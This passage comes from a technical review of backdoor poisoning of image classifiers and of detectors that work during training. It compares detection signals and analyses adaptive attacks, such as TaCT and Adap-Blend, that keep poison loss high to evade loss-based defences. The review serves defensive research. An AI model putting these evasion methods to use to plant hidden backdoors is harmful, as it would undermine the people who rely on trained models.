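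A low poison rate also hides poison from detectors that compare whole classes. When Liu and colleagues reduced the rate to 1% (and to 10% of the target class for the clean-label attack), the mutual information of the target class nearly matched that of the other classes. The poisoned images themselves were still unusual, and for Blend and WaNet their mutual information quickly fell almost to zero. A method like AGPD, which first looks for a class with an unusual spread of gradients, would therefore probably lose its signal sooner than one that scores each example separately.

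In the published tests, poison rate affects confusion training the least. Hammoudeh and Lowd's influence method probably works less well at both very low and high rates.

### How test conditions flatter detectors

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, about a third of them on defences that work during training. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1k. The vast majority were tested only against dirty-label attacks, mostly with simple, visible patches. Early loss works best under these conditions, so a good average over standard attacks is weak evidence that it can detect sample-specific or clean-label poison.

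Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with four network architectures, three datasets and five attacks. The results varied substantially with the setup, and defences that did well on easy datasets often did worse on harder ones. Among the main problems, they list biased choices of settings and missing information about running time and how defences affect clean data.

Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to configure some of the baseline defences. They had Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE remove a number of images based on the true poison rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also chose the size of the isolated sample for Anti-Backdoor Learning because they knew their poison rates were low. These choices favour the baselines, so the failures of Anti-Backdoor Learning on Dynamic and ISSBA are more convincing, but its good results on patches might be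 worse in practice.

### Signals and triggers compared

The table covers image classifiers. "Inferred" marks an expectation based on how the signal works or on a related result, and "not measured" means that none of the papers cited here measured it.

| Trigger | Low early loss | Gradients | Few forgetting events | Still learnable when clean learning is disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Measured: works from 0.3%, but cropping can reverse the order | Measured: influence method removed 87.6% of pixel and faint-noise poison | Inferred: works if cropping doesn't hide the patch | Measured: confusion training found 100% at 0.3% |
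| Blended image | Measured: works from 0.3% | Measured: strong agreement among poison gradients | Measured: too weak for a filter | Measured: 100% at 0.3% |
| Sinusoidal wave | Measured: unstable at 2% | Inferred: similar to a blended image | Not measured | Measured: 100% at 2% |
| Warp | Measured: mixed at 5%, depends on settings | Inferred: weak early, stronger later | Not measured | Measured: 96.5% at 5% |
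| Sample-specific | Measured: fails for ISSBA at 2% and Dynamic at 0.3%, works for Dynamic at 1% | Inferred: better in later layers, where the triggers have more in common | Not measured | Measured: 99.8–100% |
| Clean-label | Measured: mixed, with a large loss of accuracy in the retest | Measured: EPIC cut Sleeper Agent from 78.5% to 11.6% success | Not measured | Measured: 100% for Turner and colleagues' attack, poor for Wicked Oddities, mixed for Narcissus |
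| Targeted, no trigger | Measured only at 10%: works | Measured: EPIC cut success to 0–15% | Not measured | Measured: 5–70% success after confusion training |

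## Attacks designed to weaken the signals

In 2021, Li and colleagues wrote that an attack could escape Anti-Backdoor Learning's threshold by keeping the loss on its poisoned examples high, but that it was not yet clear how to design one without manipulating the training procedure. An attacker who runs the training can add a term to the loss to do this, while one who only supplies data has to find images and labels that ordinary training fits slowly.

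An attack that does this, TaCT, already existed in a 2021 paper by Tang and others, which Li and colleagues cite for its detector. Several of the researchers who developed confusion training later designed two more, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. All three attacks target detectors that examine a finished model's internal representations, but they also make the poison harder to fit, which undermines detectors based on early loss.

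### Triggered examples that keep their true label

In an ordinary attack with one target class, every triggered training image has the target label. In these three attacks, some triggered images keep their true label, so the trigger predicts the target class less reliably.

In TaCT, the label of a triggered picture depends on what the picture shows. A truck with the trigger might get the label "bird" while a dog with the trigger stays "dog". A model can fit both, but it has to tell trucks from dogs first, so it can't learn the backdoor much sooner than the clean task. The drawback for the attacker is a narrower backdoor, which works on trucks but not on dogs.

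The small two-class model shows what happens when the model can't tell the two kinds of triggered image apart. Let $\rho$ be the share of the data with the trigger and a false label, as before, and $\kappa$ the share with the trigger and its true label. The true-label images push the trigger's weight back down, so the first training step changes the margin of a poisoned example by

$$\Delta m_{\text{poison}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big((\rho-\kappa)\,a^2 - q\,c\,b^2\Big).$$

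With the earlier settings and 5% poison, this gain was 0.060 for a poisoned example and 0.040 for a clean one. Adding images that have the trigger but keep their true labels, in an amount equal to 2.5% of the data, cuts the poisoned example's gain to 0.010, so the model now learns the clean examples first.

The loss on the poison also stops falling well above zero. Two thirds of the triggered examples have the target label, so the best probability the model can give that label is 2/3, for a loss of 0.41. Clean examples with fitting labels settle at about 0.11, so a detector that picks out the lowest losses would pick clean examples. The attack still works on every triggered input, because 2/3 is more than the other class gets. Attack success depends only on which class ranks first, whereas a loss near zero requires near-certainty. (A deep network can memorise individual images and push both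 losses lower, but that usually takes longer than learning a shared pattern.)

The same reasoning from the small model suggests, without measurements to confirm it, that other signals would weaken too. At a probability of 2/3, the error norm $\lVert p-y\rVert$ is 0.47, so the gradient on the poison would never become tiny. The margin is only 0.69, so changes in the weights could flip the model's answer more easily and produce more forgetting events.

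Images that carry the trigger but keep their true label use up some of the images the attacker can alter, and they cancel part of the poison's effect. In the version of WaNet that Zhu and colleagues tested, 20% of the training images, in addition to the poisoned ones, were warped but kept their true label. At a poison rate of 50%, this left only 30% of the data untouched, and the defended model's accuracy on clean images dropped.

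### Early loss and confusion training against these attacks

Qi and colleagues ran both defences on all three attacks. The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 images reserved for confusion training.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Anti-Backdoor Learning | Confusion training, true / false positive rate | Attack success, confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
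| TaCT | 99.6% | 99.0% | 100% / 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Adap-Patch | 100% | 99.9% | 96.0% / 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 84.8% | 95.1% | 96.2% / 3.5% | 2.2% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning was ineffective here, although the same settings reduced the success rate of the plain BadNets patch to 7.7%. Qi and colleagues attribute the failure to the model fitting the poison more slowly. They don't report how much of the isolated sample was poison, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

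The defence even seems to have made Adap-Blend more successful. The same happened with Adap-Patch on GTSRB traffic signs, where the attack's success rate rose from 53.4% to 74.7%. If the isolated images were mostly clean, the model would have unlearned some of what it knew about clean images. The truck features in a triggered image would then do less to stop the model from labelling it "bird". Accuracy for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.0% to 85.7%, which fits this explanation.

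Confusion training makes a model unable to distinguish triggered trucks from triggered dogs. Suppose half of the triggered images have the label "bird" and the other half are spread evenly over nine other classes. The model then does best by predicting "bird" whenever it detects the trigger, because that label is nine times as common as any other. This may be why the method still finds nearly all the poison. On GTSRB, it found between 94.2% and 98.5%, and none of the attacks succeeded more than 1.9% of the time after retraining.

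SPECTRE, which examines internal representations, detected at least 77.8% of the poison from each attack on CIFAR-10 but none on GTSRB. Against each of the eleven other defences in the comparison, at least one of the three attacks still had a success rate of 20% or more on at least one dataset.

A smaller reserved set makes these attacks harder to detect. With 250 reserved clean images, the true positive rate stayed at 100% for TaCT but fell to 92.7% for Adap-Blend and 84.3% for Adap-Patch, and the method flagged 17% to 21% of the clean training images. After retraining, though, Adap-Patch succeeded only 0.6% of the time. If the attack used 150 poisoned images, about 24 remained, evidently too few to outweigh the contradictory examples. Those examples make the trigger harder to learn, which hides the poison during training but can also make the remaining poisoned images harmless.

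True-label images also affected the decoy-shortcut defence. Zhu and colleagues report that its side branch needed more epochs to capture WaNet and Dynamic, which both include such images. When they removed the loss term that keeps the two branches' internal descriptions apart, the defence still stopped BadNets and Blend completely, but WaNet succeeded 82.8% of the time and Dynamic 65.1%. True-label images can't be the only cause of these failures, because SIG, a clean-label attack without them, succeeded 73.4% of the time in the same test.

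### Backdoors that depend on the clean task

Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows how confusion training works could make the backdoor depend on clean features. TaCT does this to some extent, and an all-to-all attack does it for every class.

An all-to-all attack poisoned 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10. Confusion training detected 86.6% of them, leaving about 67 in the data, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean images. A retrained model had an attack success rate of 5.7% and an accuracy of 93.3%. The attack probably failed because the remaining poisoned images were divided among ten pairs of classes, with about seven for each. All-to-all attacks are harder to detect, but they need poisoned images for every pair.

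Most triggers add something unnatural to the picture, which makes the poison easy to fit and may also make it easier to detect. The rotation attack avoids this, and confusion training found only 83.6% of its poison. The attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time after retraining, but some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes, since an unusual angle can make any picture harder to classify.

Neither test is as demanding as it could be. Qi and colleagues chose two existing attacks that seemed likely to be hard for their method, but they didn't optimise either one against it. They also don't report the attacks' success rates without a defence. The poison rate was also favourable to the method, because the last round of confusion training uses 500 suspect images and exactly 500 images were poisoned. If the earlier rounds ranked the images well, nearly all the data in that round would have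 been poisoned.

They acknowledge that their analysis may lead to stronger attacks. Later tests support that caution, since the method had much more difficulty with Narcissus and Wicked Oddities. Neither attack has to be learned slowly to evade detection.

### Evasion that fails in a new training run

Zhu and colleagues optimised attacks against their own defence, which relies on the side branch learning the backdoor first. Their attacker has the whole clean dataset and knows the network's architecture, but can't interfere once the defender starts training. The attacker therefore trains a stand-in model and adjusts each poisoned picture to suit it, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

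They tried three goals for these adjustments. The first keeps the stand-in model uncertain about the poison, so it learns the poison slowly. The second prevents the side branch from learning the poison. The third makes the internal description of a poisoned picture resemble that of the original.

| What the attack tries to change | Attack success in the attacker's run | Attack success with the defence |
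|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | 99.99% | 0% |
| Learning in the side branch | 99.84% in the main branch, 55.59% in the side branch | 0.01% |
| Difference from clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

All three attacks planted a backdoor in the stand-in model, but they all failed against the defence. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the adjustments transfer poorly to a new model. The attacker fits them to the stand-in model's weights as it trains. The defender's model starts from different random weights and develops different features, so an adjustment that works on the stand-in model may have little effect on the defender's.

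This conclusion needs a control that they don't report, a fresh training run without the defence. If the backdoor failed there too, the failure could not be credited to the defence. For the second attack, there is some evidence against that possibility, because the side branch still learned the poison first during the defended run. The backdoor had therefore survived in the data, and only the attempt to keep it out of the side branch had failed. There is no comparable evidence for the first attack.

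Accuracy on clean images rose from 88.2% to 94.5% in the first test. This doesn't show that the defence improves a model, because the attacker optimised for only 10 epochs, compared with 200 for training in the main experiments.

Triggered images that keep their true labels don't have this transfer problem. They change how often the trigger and the target label occur together, and that frequency is the same for every model trained on the dataset. The pixel adjustments depend on one model's weights, which the attacker can't set in advance. An attacker could look for adjustments that work across many training runs, but these three tests don't cover that case.

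### Whether a slow attack must be weak or need more poison

Li and colleagues argue that a hard-to-learn trigger gives a weak backdoor or requires much more poisoned data. Their results partly support this. SIG, one of the slower attacks to be learned, almost always succeeded at a poison rate of 10% but only 62.1% of the time at 1%. BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic stayed above 97% at the lower rate.

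The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues fits this pattern less well. The model learned the poison quickly at a 10% poisoning rate, yet the attack's success rate was only 54.4% at a 1% poisoning rate. SIG is also a clean-label attack, so both may need more poison because the model can classify the poisoned images without the trigger, regardless of how quickly it learns them.

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured how much poison different backdoors need. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of poison and noted the poisoning rate at which attack success reached the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. Their baseline was a large, obvious patch covering 5% of the input. The other backdoors had to meet a further requirement.

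| Backdoor | Poison rate at the midpoint | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 0.006% | 3 |
| Clean-label (a strengthened Narcissus) | 0.018% | 9 |
| Trigger with two target labels, chosen by the picture's true class | 0.053% | about 27 |
| Single pixel | 0.194% | 97 |
| Patch that moves and changes size | 0.256% | 128 |

Every extra requirement increased the amount of poison needed, by a factor of 3 to 43. The backdoor with two target labels is the most similar to TaCT, because in both the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. It needed about nine times as much poison as the large patch.

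In the small model, the trigger's effect grows with $\rho a^2$, so the amount of poison needed is inversely proportional to the trigger's squared strength. The large patch changes about 154 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and a single pixel changes 3. If each changed number contributes equally, the pixel should need about 50 times as much poison. The measured factor was 32, which is rough agreement at best, given only three images at the lower end.

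Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain the pattern with a general argument that each additional objective, including evading defences, leaves the model with less signal to learn from. But they don't prove it, and none of the backdoors in the table was designed to evade a detector that monitors training. A single pixel is hard for a person to see, but a model may still learn it quickly once there is enough poison.

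The experiments also measured the amount of poison needed, not the speed of learning. The models trained for only 10 epochs, so some of the extra poison may have made up for the short training. The amounts are also small in absolute terms, since 150 poisoned images are enough for any backdoor in the table.

They also list the poison rates that other papers used, but these rates aren't necessarily the lowest that work. ISSBA, listed at 10%, also worked at 2% in tests by Qi and colleagues.

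For some attacks, the small model does imply a link between how fast the backdoor is learned and how strong it is. If the attacker can change only the strength of the trigger, the product $\rho a^2$ determines both how fast the trigger's weight grows at first and how readily a regularised model learns the backdoor. A weaker trigger is then learned more slowly and is less effective, and adding poison to restore the effect also restores the speed.

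This doesn't extend to every attack. Using less poison slows the learning of a backdoor, but the small model still ended up with a working backdoor at a poison rate of 0.2%. Attackers can also include triggered images with their true labels. As long as slightly more than half of the triggered examples have the target label, the attack can succeed every time in the small model while the loss on the poison stays near 0.69, its value before training. It is therefore impossible to prove that a successful attack always has a low loss on its poison. This is only an empirical regularity for common triggers, and it has exceptions.

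Weakening the signals can make an attack less effective, but the size of the drop varies by attack and dataset. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Adap-Blend succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary blended trigger. Adap-Patch lost almost half of its effectiveness on GTSRB but none on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded every time and Anti-Backdoor Learning barely affected it.

Defenders can force attackers to poison more examples by changing ordinary training settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched for settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random label noise, that make a model less likely to learn from a handful of examples. For the five backdoors in the table, the amount of poison needed rose by a factor of 2.7 to 5.3, and accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Raising the amount needed tenfold lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The settings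 also reduced accuracy on a class with only 500 training images, because they make rare clean examples harder to learn as well.

Training settings that force the attacker to use more poison might not help a detector based on early loss. More poison normally speeds up learning of the trigger, but these settings also slow the learning of rare patterns, including the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave combining these settings with defences such as Anti-Backdoor Learning to future work.
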